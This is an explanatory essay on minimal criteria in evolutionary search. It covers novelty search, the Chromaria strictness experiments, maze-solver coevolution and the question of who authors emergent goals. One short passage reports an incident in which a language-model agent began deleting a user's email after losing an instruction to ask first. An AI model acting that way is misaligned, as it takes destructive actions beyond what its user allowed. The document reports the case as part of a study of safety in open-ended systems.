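# Minimal criteria, open-ended coevolution and the authorship of goals

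## What is a minimal criterion, and what does authoring a goal mean?

A minimal criterion is a pass-or-fail condition that decides which candidates in an evolutionary algorithm survive or reproduce. A candidate that barely passes has the same standing as one that passes easily. Most evolutionary algorithms instead score every candidate and favour the high scorers, which works well for solving a known problem but poorly for finding things nobody was looking for. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) give the example of a precursor to wings, which an algorithm that selects for walking speed discards because it doesn't improve walking speed.

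Researchers who use minimal criteria mostly want an open-ended process, their term for one that keeps producing new and more complex things instead of settling down. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) adopts a more formal definition from Hughes and colleagues, with two conditions. If an observer stops learning at some point, the process must keep producing things that are harder for them to predict, and an observer who has watched for longer must predict those things better. Television noise fails the second condition because watching more of it doesn't improve an observer's predictions.

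A criterion that rules out few outcomes does little to determine which one occurs. If a robot counts as a success whenever it solves any maze, the criterion cannot explain why a run produced these particular mazes and robots. The goals that come out of such a run might belong to the people who wrote the criterion, to the evolving system, or to nobody.

### How evolutionary search works

An evolutionary algorithm starts from a population, a set of candidate solutions that a program often generates at random. Each candidate is stored as a genotype, a data structure such as a list of numbers, and the format of that structure is called the encoding. *Evolutionary Computation*, an entry in an encyclopedia of artificial life, lists three more parts. A fitness function scores each candidate. A selection function picks some of them based on their scores. Variation operators then make new genotypes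 from those of the selected candidates, either by mutation, which alters a genotype at random, or by recombination, which mixes two. The program scores the new candidates and repeats the process.

In much of the work on minimal criteria, the candidates are controllers for simulated robots. The controller is usually a neural network, which takes sensor readings as numbers, multiplies and adds them using adjustable weights, and outputs commands to the motors. The genotype holds the weights, or a recipe for building the network. Mutation changes the weights blindly and selection keeps the controllers that work, without the calculus that ordinary deep learning uses to work out how each weight should change.

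In coevolution, the success of one population depends on another that is also evolving. Stanley and colleagues illustrate this with giraffes and trees. Trees were one solution to the problem of surviving and reproducing, and their existence made it possible for an animal to live by eating from them. Minimal criterion coevolution applies the idea to mazes and the robots that solve them. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) introduced a system that generates problems while it solves them.

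### Five robots

Five robots start from the same spot and travel 2, 6, 7, 11 and 30 metres in a minute. A designer could rank them by distance and let the top two reproduce, or could set a minimal criterion of 5 metres and give every robot that meets it an equal chance of reproducing. Each robot's expected share of the next generation under each rule is as follows.

| Distance travelled | Best two reproduce | All past 5 metres reproduce |
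|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0% | 0% |
| 6 m | 0% | 25% |
| 7 m | 0% | 25% |
| 11 m | 50% | 25% |
| 30 m | 50% | 25% |

Suppose only the 6-metre robot hops. Under ranking, hopping disappears in a single generation, but under the criterion it survives, and the robot's descendants have time to become good at it or turn it into something else.

The two rules also differ in whether a robot's selection depends on its rivals. If a sixth robot arrives and travels 12 metres, the 11-metre robot loses its place in the ranking but still passes the criterion. *Competitive interactions affect introgression and population viability amidst maladaptive hybridization* describes a similar distinction in biology. Under hard selection, an organism's fitness depends on how well it suits its environment, regardless of the other organisms, while under soft selection, organisms compete for a limited number of places and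 only their relative standing matters. Computer memory is also limited, so when more robots pass than the population can hold, another rule has to remove some. Removing robots at random keeps the test pass-or-fail, but removing the slowest reintroduces ranking.

The designer chooses how strict the criterion is. With the bar at 1 metre all five robots pass, and with the bar at 20 metres only one does, which is stricter than letting the best two through. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes a method with a parameter for strictness, which ranges from 0, where the whole population passes, to 1, where only the fittest individual does. That method raises the bar as the population's scores improve, so it is partly a ranking. A criterion that every possible candidate meets does not select among them, so one of the conditions for open-endedness that Soros and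 Stanley proposed in 2014 was that the criterion be nontrivial, with the corollary that the candidate that starts the run must already meet it. Stanley and colleagues present these conditions as a working hypothesis and expect them to change.

### Two meanings of "weak"

A weak test is a minimal criterion that rules out few possible outcomes, so it does little to determine which one results. Picking one maze from a million takes about twenty yes-or-no answers. A test that 900,000 of the mazes would pass supplies about 0.15 of one answer's worth of information, and the rest has to come from elsewhere. If only ten of the million would pass, the test supplies between sixteen and seventeen answers' worth.

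Population geneticists mean something different by weak selection. *Weak Negative and Positive Selection and the Drift Load at Splice Sites* defines selection as weak when the fitness differences between variants are of the order of 1/*N*ₑ. *N*ₑ is the effective population size, roughly the number of breeding individuals that would produce the observed amount of random fluctuation. For an *N*ₑ of 1,000, the difference is about 0.1 per cent. Drift, the change that comes from random variation and sampling, can then spread a slightly worse variant to the whole population. *A Nearly Neutral Model of Molecular Signatures of Natural Selection* explains that more mutations fall into this range in smaller populations.

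A test that most candidates pass can still select strongly against those that fail. The 5-metre bar excludes only one robot in five, but that robot, the 2-metre one, has no offspring. Under weak selection it would have had very slightly fewer offspring than the others. Theorists of speciation have studied this situation as "holey" landscapes, in which every genotype is either viable, with fitness 1, or inviable, with fitness 0. Selection removes all the inviable genotypes but doesn't favour any viable genotype over another.

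*Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* reports that a population on a network of equally fit genotypes tends to gather where each genotype has many viable neighbours, so that most mutations do no harm. Drift among the survivors is therefore not entirely random. If a typical mutation changes a robot's distance by a metre or two, the 6-metre robot will often have offspring that fail, and the 30-metre robot almost never will. The extra 24 metres give the faster robot no direct benefit, but they give its line an advantage that nobody wrote into the test.

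Real populations also rarely have survivors of exactly equal fitness. *A dynamical theory of speciation on holey adaptive landscapes* notes that dividing genotypes into viable and inviable leaves out small fitness differences, and predicts that at a finer scale, evolution among the viable ones proceeds by the spread of weakly selected variants. So weak selection, in the geneticist's sense, may well occur among individuals that pass an easy test, though a designer does not choose that selection just by setting an easy test.

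### Challenges and goals

A challenge is an environment or task that agents have to solve, such as a maze or an obstacle course. A goal is whatever earns an agent reward or survival. A process can produce endless challenges without changing the goal, and much loose talk about systems that "invent their own goals" comes from confusing the two.

The distinction has a precise form in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A task consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to the agent, the rules by which actions change the state, the starting conditions and a reward function. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, warn against confusing a task with a goal. They define a goal as a pair, *g* = (*z*, *R*), where *z* is a compact description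 of what the agent is to achieve and *R* is a function that measures progress towards it. Moving a wall in a maze changes the rules of movement and so makes a new task, but the goal stays the same if the description is still "reach the exit" and *R* still measures progress towards that. Rewarding the agent for mapping the maze instead would give it a new goal, even if no walls moved.

Colas and colleagues note that in the usual setting with many goals, engineers fix the set of goals in advance and supply the reward functions. They call agents "autotelic" if the agents generate their own goals and their own measure of success. They also draw on a stricter definition from psychology, in which a goal is a mental representation of some future thing that an organism is committed to approaching or avoiding. A controller that evolved to reach exits might have no such representation and might only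 turn left at every wall. It has a goal in the sense that selection kept it for reaching the exit, but perhaps not in any other sense.

### Three levels of objective

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish an ideal objective, explicit incentives and agent incentives, which can differ from one another. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, including wishes that usually go unstated, such as that the result should do no harm. The explicit incentives are the algorithm's actual selection pressures. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents in effect optimise, and they arise when the search produces agents that can learn.

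Ecoffet and colleagues' main example treats biological evolution as if someone had run it to obtain beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, not to be intelligent. The agent incentives are human desires. Hunger and sexual desire served survival and reproduction in the ancestral environment, but people now use birth control, and in rich countries more of them die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth in human life depends on people having moved beyond the incentive that produced them, so they do not regard the gap between that incentive and human desires as purely a defect.

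In ordinary optimisation, the explicit incentive nearly always translates the ideal objective directly. Someone who wants an accurate classifier, for example, rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is closer to a guess about which conditions will lead to good results, and Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy. A minimal criterion is an explicit incentive of this indirect kind. The designer may hope for a wide range of skilled navigators, but the code requires only that each robot solve a maze. If the weights of a robot's network stay fixed while it runs, the robot does not learn, so there are no agent incentives to examine.

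Sheth and colleagues have since extended this argument, writing that values in open-ended systems emerge from the dynamics of the process and are not specified as an objective. They warn that designers may build the wrong values into the process, or that the system may develop drives that depart from the process's implicit incentives. Their work is a position paper, and the incidents it cites involve agents built on language models, including one that began deleting a user's email after losing an instruction to ask first. The emergence of values in populations evolving under a minimal criterion is still a hypothesis.

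### Where an outcome is settled

Four parts of a search can settle what comes out of it: the encoding, the proposal mechanism, the test and the dynamics.

The encoding limits what a run can produce. If it describes a maze as walls on a grid, no run will ever produce a maze with a moving door. The encoding of the agents also matters. *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (2025) reports that indirect encodings, in which the genotype is a recipe for a network, escape dead ends more easily than direct ones but fail to transfer skills from one task to another.

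The proposal mechanism, which may be random mutation, a trained generator or a language model, produces new candidates within that space. The test then removes some of them. Different mechanisms can produce very different populations even when the test is the same.

Dynamics are the regular tendencies of the whole process that no one specified as an aim. One is the pull towards genotypes that withstand mutation. Another is path dependence, in which what appears early limits or opens up what can appear later. Drift determines whatever is still undecided. To help measure its effect, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a search for a while, then forking it into independent copies with different random seeds and seeing how far they diverge. If the copies end up far apart, accidents after the fork determined much of their outcome.

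*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) shows how the parts fit together in a system that evolves a population of language models alongside a population of tasks. The encoding represents each task as a question, an answer and Python code that scores responses. The proposal mechanism is a large language model, which receives an existing task and an instruction to make it harder, easier or different, depending on how many of the evolving models can solve it. The tests are lenient. The system discards tasks that no model solves and restores their parent tasks, and it discards models whose output a judge model finds to be gibberish. New tasks descend from old ones, starting with a hand-picked set, so early tasks can shape later ones. The system is a mixed case, however, because it then uses scores to select among the models that pass,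 favouring those that solve many tasks or that differ from better models.

### Who authors a goal

As a working definition, authoring a goal means being its source in a way that includes control over it. Being one of its causes is not enough. The random seed of a run is a cause of everything the run produces, but no one would call the seed an author. Theories of what makes a goal one's own disagree about how much control authorship requires, and what kind.

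The designers are the obvious candidates for authorship. They write the encoding and the test, choose the proposal mechanism and can stop the run, but if the test is weak, this may not give them control over the particular goals that emerge. The author may instead be the system, meaning either the whole evolving process or a single agent within it, and these two claims need different evidence. An autotelic agent, which sets its own targets, seems a better candidate than a fixed controller, although engineers wrote the procedure it uses to set them. Finally, a goal may have no author. If dynamics and drift determined it, it has a history and causes, but nobody controlled it.

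The answer can vary from goal to goal within one run, and it can differ between the explicit incentives and the agent incentives. Sometimes the question does not arise for the new material, because it adds challenges without adding a goal. For example, a run may fill its archive with thousands of mazes that no one foresaw, while every robot in it still has to reach the exit, as in the first generation.

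## How strict must a pass-or-fail test be?

Novelty search has no goal. It rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, and where there are very many ways to be different, it can spend most of its effort on uninteresting differences. To address this, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced minimal criteria to evolutionary computation in 2010, adding a pass-or-fail test so that only candidates with some basic competence could reproduce. If the test is too hard, the search barely moves, and if it is too easy, the search may wander as before. The most direct evidence on strictness comes from Chromaria, an artificial world in which experimenters can set the test to any level.

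### Novelty search

To measure novelty, an experimenter first describes each behaviour as a list of numbers, such as the coordinates of the place where a robot stops. Each behaviour is then a point in a space, and a candidate counts as novel if few others lie near it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use the mean distance to the *k* nearest neighbours:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + dist(*x*, μ₂) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)]

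Here *x* is the candidate's behaviour, μ₁ is the behaviour closest to it, μ₂ is the next closest, and so on. If *k* is 3 and the three nearest robots stopped 2, 3 and 7 metres away, the novelty is 4. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of past candidates that were highly novel when they first appeared, which makes the search less likely to return to behaviours it has already found. The candidates with the highest novelty reproduce, so novelty search does rank its candidates, though not by how well they perform any task.

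The value of *k* matters little within a broad range. *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2015) tested six values between 1 and 199 on six mazes, with 30 runs per maze for each configuration. With each kind of archive, a *k* of 15 gave the best success rate or one statistically indistinguishable from it.

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in a maze within a fixed time. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions, and four more showed roughly where the goal lay. The robot's neural network evolved under NEAT, a method that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. Some runs selected robots for stopping in new places, some for stopping close to the goal, and some at random. The hard maze had dead ends near the goal, so a successful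 robot's ancestors had to include some that finished further away. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that could reach the goal.

| Maze | Selection for novelty | Selection for closeness to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

Removing two of the maze's outer walls ruined novelty search. In a closed maze, a robot can stop somewhere new only by getting further through it, so selection for novelty favours networks that steer around walls. With the two walls gone, a robot can reach a new place by driving off across the empty plane at a slightly different angle, which takes no skill at navigation.

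This failure seems to come from regions that are easy to reach but irrelevant to the task. The number of possible behaviours doesn't explain it by itself, because when Lehman and Stanley described each robot in the closed maze by 200 positions along its path (400 numbers instead of two), novelty search did about as well as before. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* gives a clear example of such regions, in a task where a swarm of simulated robots had to share one charging station. When each swarm was described by its number of survivors and their average energy, novelty search consistently found swarms in which four or five robots survived. The experimenters then added two more measures, how much the robots moved and how far they were from the station. Novelty search explored a wide range of movements and distances, but in nearly all the regions it visited, at most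 one robot survived.

### Adding a minimal criterion

In minimal criteria novelty search, a candidate that fails the test cannot reproduce, and those that pass compete on novelty as usual. For the maze without outer walls, the test could be whether the robot stays inside. This test restricts which behaviours survive, and the novelty score favours variety among them. Neither rewards getting closer to the goal, so a robot that stops a metre short of it has no advantage over one that never left the start, unless its stopping place is more unusual.

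The outer walls of the closed maze had imposed a similar limit, which is why removing them did so much damage. A rule against leaving the maze restores that limit in another form. A robot blocked by a wall can turn round and try another corridor, but a robot that breaks the rule leaves no descendants. In 2010 Lehman and Stanley tried the combined method on two maze tasks, and according to *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* it found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or a conventional fitness function.

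The same article sets out three difficulties. Choosing the test takes knowledge of the domain, and a poor choice can shut out whole types of solution. If no candidate passes, the search has no basis for selection and becomes random, so the experimenter may first have to evolve a starting candidate that passes. And if the test is very demanding, most mutants of a successful candidate fail it. When one mutant in a hundred passes, the other 99 simulations produce no parents for the next generation.

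### A threshold that rises during the run

Progressive minimal criteria novelty search, a method from 2012, avoids the need for a special starting candidate by beginning with a test that everyone passes. It uses an ordinary fitness score, but only as a threshold. The threshold starts at the lowest possible score, usually zero, and then moves up according to this rule:

*m*(new) = *m*(old) + *S* × max(0, *v* − *m*(old))

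Here *m* is the threshold, *v* is the score at a chosen percentile of the current population, and *S* sets how quickly the threshold moves toward *v*. The swarm experiments used the median for *v* and 0.25 for *S*. If the threshold is 0.20 and the median score is 0.60, the threshold rises by a quarter of the gap, to 0.30. If the median stays at 0.60, the next update raises it to 0.375. If the median then drops to 0.25, the threshold stays at 0.375, because the rule never lowers it. Candidates at or above the threshold keep their novelty score, and those below it get zero.

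On the charging task, the progressive method undid much of the harm caused by the two extra measures. Over 30 runs, it reached significantly higher fitness than plain novelty search when the description had four numbers, and about the same fitness when it had two. It also covered the same broad range of behaviours, with more of the search concentrated on swarms that survived. Selection on fitness alone did badly, and in 10 of its 30 runs it barely improved on the random starting population. Some of those runs settled on robots that hardly moved, which saved energy and so survived a little longer, but didn't find the charger.

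The method did less well in the 2015 maze experiments, where Gomes and colleagues found it generally ineffective. It beat plain novelty search in two mazes where closeness to the goal was a fairly good guide, but did worse in two highly deceptive ones. They attributed its poor results to deception. This is plausible, because robots on the right route may finish further from the goal than robots stuck in a nearby dead end. A threshold based on closeness then removes the wrong robots, and raising it makes the error worse. Two methods that selected on a combination of novelty and closeness, without any cut-off, solved the mazes more often.

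### Chromaria

All these methods rank the candidates that pass, which makes it hard to see what the test does by itself. Chromaria uses only a pass-or-fail test. Soros and Stanley (2014) built it to study the four conditions for open-ended evolution proposed in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*. One is a nontrivial minimal criterion. The others are that new individuals must create new ways of passing the criterion, that individuals must themselves decide where and how they interact with the world, and that the encoding must not limit the size and complexity of their bodies.

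A creature in Chromaria is a flat, coloured shape with a neural network of up to 30,448 connections. The network receives a compass heading and the colours of a patch of ground at the creature's front, and its outputs control turning, speed and whether the creature tries to "plant". A creature that tries to plant stops moving permanently. If its colours are close enough to those of the ground, it becomes a parent and its body stays in place as new ground for others to match. At the start, the only places to plant are a coloured border and the white background. As bodies accumulate, later creatures have more colour combinations they can match.

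The matching rule sorts every pixel into one of eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta. It compares each colour's share of the body with its share of the patch of ground, and adds up the eight differences. In 2014 a creature passed if the sum was below 1. Soros and Stanley counted this as 1 out of a possible 8, a difference of 12.5 per cent, and so a matching threshold of 87.5 per cent.

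The percentages make the test sound stricter than it is. The body's shares add up to 100 per cent, and so do the ground's, so the eight differences can never total more than 2. On the 2014 scale, a 95 per cent threshold requires a total below 0.4, and a 75 per cent threshold requires a total below 2. The next table gives the author's own calculations for a creature that is half magenta and half blue under the three settings.

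| Ground under the sensors | Sum of differences | 95% | 87.5% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% magenta, 45% blue, 10% white | 0.2 | pass | pass | pass |
| 30% magenta, 30% blue, 40% white | 0.8 | fail | pass | pass |
| 10% magenta, 90% white | 1.8 | fail | fail | pass |
| 100% white | 2.0 | fail | fail | fail |

At 95 per cent, more than four fifths of a creature's colouring has to match the ground, and at 87.5 per cent, more than half. At 75 per cent, a creature fails on colour only if it shares no category with the ground.

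At the same threshold, a population can grow or stagnate depending on whether its creatures open up new ways of passing. In their first experiment, Soros and Stanley kept the threshold at 87.5 per cent but made planted creatures invisible to one another in half of the runs, leaving only the border and the background to match. They did 20 runs of 50,000 reproductions each, split between two starting creatures. The population spread and diversified in every run where creatures could sense each other, and in none where they could not. The variance of the creatures' paths was 1,273 with sensing and 380 without it for one starting creature, and 1,579 and 625 for the other. A second population can also create new ways of passing, as mazes do when they evolve alongside robots.

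Runs that began with a magenta and blue creature tended to end with a ring of mostly black creatures around the middle of the world, although none had been black at the start. Soros and Stanley could not say why the ring seemed inevitable. It had no obvious source in the rules, since nothing in the test refers to black. Chance alone is a poor explanation because the ring recurred from run to run.

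### Fifty runs at four levels of strictness

In 2016, Soros, Cheney and Stanley published the main experiment on strictness in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*. They ran Chromaria 50 times from a single starting creature. Twenty runs used the old threshold of 87.5 per cent, ten used 95 per cent, ten used 75 per cent, and ten had no test. Each run lasted for 350,000 reproductions, which took five to seven days.

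The program keeps up to 100 successful planters in a queue. The planter at the front produces a mutated offspring, which starts on top of its parent and has to move away before it plants, because any attempt in its first 25 time steps is invalid. If the offspring plants successfully, it joins the back of the queue, and the oldest parent drops out if the queue is full. If the offspring fails, the program removes it. The parent normally returns to the back of the queue and may reproduce again. Matching the ground more closely than the rule demands doesn't improve a creature's place in the queue.

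Soros and colleagues measured diversity by dividing the possible body colours into a cube of 216 bins, with six along each side for red, green and blue. They counted how many bins the population visited over a whole run. Every 250 reproductions, they also counted the queue's disjoint components, which are groups of occupied bins that do not touch any other group. A population of near-identical creatures forms one component, while several distinct colour types form several. A population spread over every bin would also form one, but a queue of 100 creatures cannot fill 216 bins, so a figure near 1 indicates convergence.

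| Test | Runs | Colour bins filled, of 216 | Mean disjoint components | Planting success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | 1.34 | roughly doubled |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | 2.24 | roughly doubled |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | 8.59 | roughly doubled |
| None | 10 | 216 | 12.16 | fell to zero |

The strict test kept the creatures close to the magenta and blue of the one that began the run. The rule doesn't mention colour. Those colours came from the border and from the starting creature, whose body the experimenters had bred by selecting forms by hand. In these runs, a stricter test made the result depend more on the starting conditions.

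Relaxing the test to 87.5 per cent more than tripled the number of bins filled but added only about one component. At any moment, the population was nearly as coherent as under the strict test, but it moved much further over the run. At 75 per cent, the population split into many colour types and reached every bin.

The strictness of the test also affected how the creatures behaved. Under the strict test they evolved routines such as turning left at a magenta and blue edge and planting on reaching white. Under the moderate test the ground became so intricate that some creatures ignored colour, moved in a smooth arc and planted once they faced a certain way. The forgiving test produced the widest variety of behaviour. The best setting therefore depends on what one wants. Soros and colleagues want a balance between order and chaos, which they find in the middle of the range, but someone who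 cared only about the variety of behaviour would choose 75 per cent.

Planting success rose even though the test gives no extra reward for reliability. The likely cause is the same indirect advantage that the 30-metre robot had under the 5-metre bar. A parent whose offspring usually succeed at planting gets more of them into the queue, and the tendency spreads if it is heritable. A pass-or-fail test can therefore improve a skill well beyond the level it requires of any individual.

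### Why removing the test ended in stagnation

With no test, every creature has an offspring, even if it never tries to plant. These runs were chaotic and highly varied at first, but the creatures gradually lost the ability to plant. By the end, none of them tried to, although the program would have allowed it anywhere, and crashing into walls had become common.

Mutation explains the loss. A creature plants only if its network produces the right output at some point in its life, and random changes are more likely to break that response than to create it. Without a test, this damage accumulates, because creatures with a broken response can still have offspring. Suppose, with invented figures, that mutation breaks the response in one offspring out of 20 and practically never restores it. After 100 generations, fewer than one line in 100 would still plant. The runs were much longer, with 350,000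 reproductions, enough to replace a full queue 3,500 times. A mutation could occasionally bring planting back, but the creature would have no more offspring than its neighbours, so nothing would make the ability spread.

Once planting stops, no new bodies appear on the ground and the visible world freezes. Behaviour and the landscape stagnated, but body colours kept varying, although the creatures did nothing with them. The queue still contained about 12 separate colour groups on average, more than under any test. The runs without a test would rank at least level with all the others on both diversity measures, and only the planting rate and the pictures of the world show that anything went wrong.

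In the forgiving runs, at 75 per cent, the colour rule excluded very little, so the test mostly required a creature to move away from its birthplace and then ask to plant. That was apparently enough to sustain and improve planting behaviour for 350,000 reproductions. If so, the important step in Chromaria was to require some definite action at all, rather than to require a closer colour match.

### Strictness in bits

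Information theory measures the information in yes-or-no answers in bits. If a fraction *p* of candidates pass a test, the test narrows them by log₂(1/*p*) bits. A test that half the candidates pass supplies log₂(2) = 1 bit, and one that a hundredth pass supplies log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits.

The Chromaria results suggest that *p* can't be estimated from the share of a population that reproduces. Soros and colleagues found that strictness did not correspond to that share, and that a test could be very strict while many creatures still met it. This happens because evolution changes the candidates. In every run with a test, planting success roughly doubled. Doubling *p* removes one bit, so by this measure the test became about one bit weaker during the run, even though the threshold stayed the same.

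How strict a test is depends on which candidates one counts. Suppose one in 1,000 randomly drawn creatures could pass a test, but half the offspring of an evolved population do. The test supplies about 10 bits relative to all possible creatures and 1 bit relative to those the population actually produces. The first figure describes how far the test limits what can exist in the world, and the second describes how much it removes in each round. Most of the difference comes from what the offspring inherited. Bits from successive rounds don't simply add up, because applying the same rule a thousand times to creatures that already satisfy it narrows the outcome very little.

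The progressive method raises its threshold as scores improve, whereas Chromaria's threshold stayed fixed while the pass rate rose. The progressive threshold moves towards the population's median score but never exceeds it while the median is rising. At least half of the population therefore passes while scores are improving, and the test supplies at most 1 bit per generation. Even so, the threshold may rise to a level that almost no random controller could reach.

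Even with the right set of candidates, the figure in bits leaves out several things that mattered in these experiments. It doesn't show which candidates a test excludes, and two rules that each pass one candidate in ten may leave entirely different survivors. Nor does it show whether small mutations can lead from one survivor to another. If the candidates that pass form isolated groups, a population may be stuck in one of them even though the test permits thousands more. The figure also treats the test as fixed, whereas in Chromaria each new body changed what the next creature could match. Finally, it doesn't show how much a very weak test can differ from none at all. Going from a test that 99 per cent of candidates pass to one that all of them pass removes only about 0.014 of a bit, but ending all testing brought Chromaria to a halt.

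### What one artificial world can show

Soros and colleagues write that their result confirms that a minimal criterion is necessary for open-ended evolution. But a result from one world can't show that evolution would stop in every world that lacks such a test. The ten runs in which evolution stopped do refute the simple idea that fewer restrictions always bring more novelty, since one clear exception is enough.

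Novelty search gives some reason to doubt this. It solved the closed maze in 39 of 40 runs without a minimal criterion. The search did not settle into producing robots that crash, because a robot that crashes in the same corner as an earlier one is no longer novel and scores poorly. A maze with a fixed goal is not open-ended, so this is not a direct counterexample, but it does show that something other than a pass-or-fail test can preserve a skill. How strict a test must be probably depends on what else in the system preserves skills.

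The strictness experiment's design also limits its conclusions. The runs without a test dropped the colour match, the 25-step wait and the need to ask to plant all at once. Runs that kept the request but dropped the colour rule entirely would help separate these effects, and the 75 per cent setting only approximates them. Both the test and the main measures concern colour, so a strict colour rule was always likely to yield a narrow range of colours. Evidence on whether it also narrows behaviour comes mainly from observing the runs, and less from the numerical results. All 50 runs descend from one creature, so they cannot show how much the effect of a given threshold depends on where evolution begins.

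The strict runs, at 95 per cent, explored less in 350,000 reproductions, but they may have been slow rather than stuck. Soros and colleagues accept that a designer might make up for an overly strict test by running it for longer. Their experiment does not show how far the strict runs would have got after 10 million reproductions.

The particular thresholds have no meaning outside Chromaria. A setting of 87.5 per cent refers to eight colour categories and a particular way of adding up differences, so it can't help a maze designer decide how many metres a robot should travel. The broader pattern, in which a very strict test slows exploration and the absence of one lets abilities decay, is more likely to hold elsewhere, because mutations break complicated abilities in any encoding and a narrow test rejects most changes in any world. Soros and colleagues expect similar effects in artificial worlds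 such as Avida, where programs must copy themselves to reproduce, but strictness there is implicit in how hard it is to survive, so an experimenter can't adjust it directly. Soros (2018), in *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, also ran the further tests of the proposed conditions in Chromaria, so those results don't provide the evidence from a second world that a general claim about strictness would need.

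## How can two populations test each other?

In Chromaria, each creature that plants adds to what later creatures can match, but the experimenters wrote the matching rule and set its threshold. Minimal criterion coevolution (MCC) generates more of the test during the run. It evolves a population of mazes and a population of neural networks that steer a simulated robot, and each population tests the other. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) asked whether two such populations could produce varied, functional results without a novelty score or an archive of past behaviours. Their model was nature, where an organism only has to survive long enough to reproduce and nobody measures its novelty.

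### The two tests

A solver passes if it solves at least one maze in the current population, and a maze passes if at least one current solver solves it. In a table with a row for each solver, a column for each maze and a 1 wherever the solver reaches the exit, a solver passes if its row adds up to at least 1, and a maze passes if its column does. A row total of 10 counts for no more than one of 1, so a solver gains nothing directly by being versatile, and a maze gains nothing by being solvable in many ways.

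MCC never measures novelty, so the experimenter does not have to choose how to describe behaviour. That choice misdirected novelty search in the swarm experiments. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) credits MCC with showing that mazes and solvers can coevolve without a hand-made fitness function or behaviour descriptor. The experimenter still has to define what counts as solving a maze.

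### How a run proceeds

A random network almost never solves a maze, so a preliminary search finds networks that solve some simple mazes. The run starts with these networks and mazes, and the program then repeats the following steps.

1. It takes solvers from the front of a queue of parents, makes mutated copies and returns the parents to the back.
2. It runs each new solver in the current mazes. A solver that reaches an exit joins the queue, and the program deletes the others.
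3. It takes mazes from the front of a second queue and mutates them, for example by adding or moving a wall.
4. It runs the current solvers in each new maze, and keeps the maze if one of them reaches the exit.
5. If a queue has grown past its limit, it removes the oldest members.

The program removes members by age, so even a superb solver eventually drops out and lives on only through its descendants. The program can stop testing a maze as soon as one solver succeeds, but with 100 solvers in the queue, it has to run 100 simulations before it can reject a maze.

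### Competition, cooperation and MCC

Most coevolutionary algorithms score the individuals in each population. In competitive coevolution, an individual's score depends on how it does against its opponents. If mazes competed with robots, a maze would score a point for each robot that failed to get out, so a maze with no exit would score highest. Competition works better where each side can answer the other's advances. But Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, in *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution*, note that such arms races are hard to sustain and that the competing populations often converge early on certain kinds of behaviour.

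In cooperative coevolution, an individual's score depends on how well it performs in a team with members of the other populations. This suits problems with several parts, such as a group of robots with different roles. *Novelty Driven Cooperative Coevolution* reports that cooperative coevolutionary algorithms are biased towards stability and tend to settle too soon on partners that fit one another, even when better combinations exist. If mazes and solvers were scored as a team, they could easily do well with a straight corridor and a robot that drives forward.

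MCC rules out the maze with no exit, because no solver can pass it. It permits the corridor but gives it no advantage over a harder maze. The maze test limits how hard a maze can be but not how easy, so a population made up entirely of corridors could keep passing for ever.

Wang and colleagues see a different advantage in MCC, which is that it changes the environment. In most coevolutionary systems only the opponents change, while the rest of the environment stays as the designer made it. They argue that no amount of practice at Go or at pushing an enemy off a pedestal will produce an agent that writes poetry. The environment has to change too, and eventually so does the reward function. MCC produces new challenges throughout the run but doesn't change the solvers' goal.

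### Three mazes and three solvers

Consider an invented run with three mazes and three solvers.

| | Maze A | Maze B | Maze C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver 1 | solves | solves | fails |
| Solver 2 | solves | fails | fails |
| Solver 3 | fails | fails | solves |

All six pass. Solver 1 solves two mazes, but it has the same standing as solver 2, which solves only the easiest. Solver 3 would rank low by number of mazes solved, but it is the only one that solves maze C.

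The program now mutates maze B by adding a short wall. Solver 1 can already get past the wall and reach the exit, so the new maze, B′, joins the queue, even though it may be slightly harder than B.

Next the program mutates maze C into C′ by moving its last opening a little to the left. Solver 3 gets to the final corner, turns too late and runs out of time. Solvers 1 and 2 never get near the exit. The program deletes C′, although a small change to solver 3's weights might have been enough to solve it.

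Suppose solver 3 later has an offspring that turns a little earlier, and so could have solved C′ as well as C. The offspring joins the queue because it solves C. Its extra ability gives it no advantage, and C′ no longer exists. If mutation produces C′ again while this solver or a descendant with the same ability is in the queue, the maze will pass. If another offspring could solve C′ but had lost the ability to solve C, the program would delete it unless it could solve A or B. So a harder maze can enter only if a solver in the queue already has the skill it needs, and that skill can persist only in solvers that also pass some existing maze.

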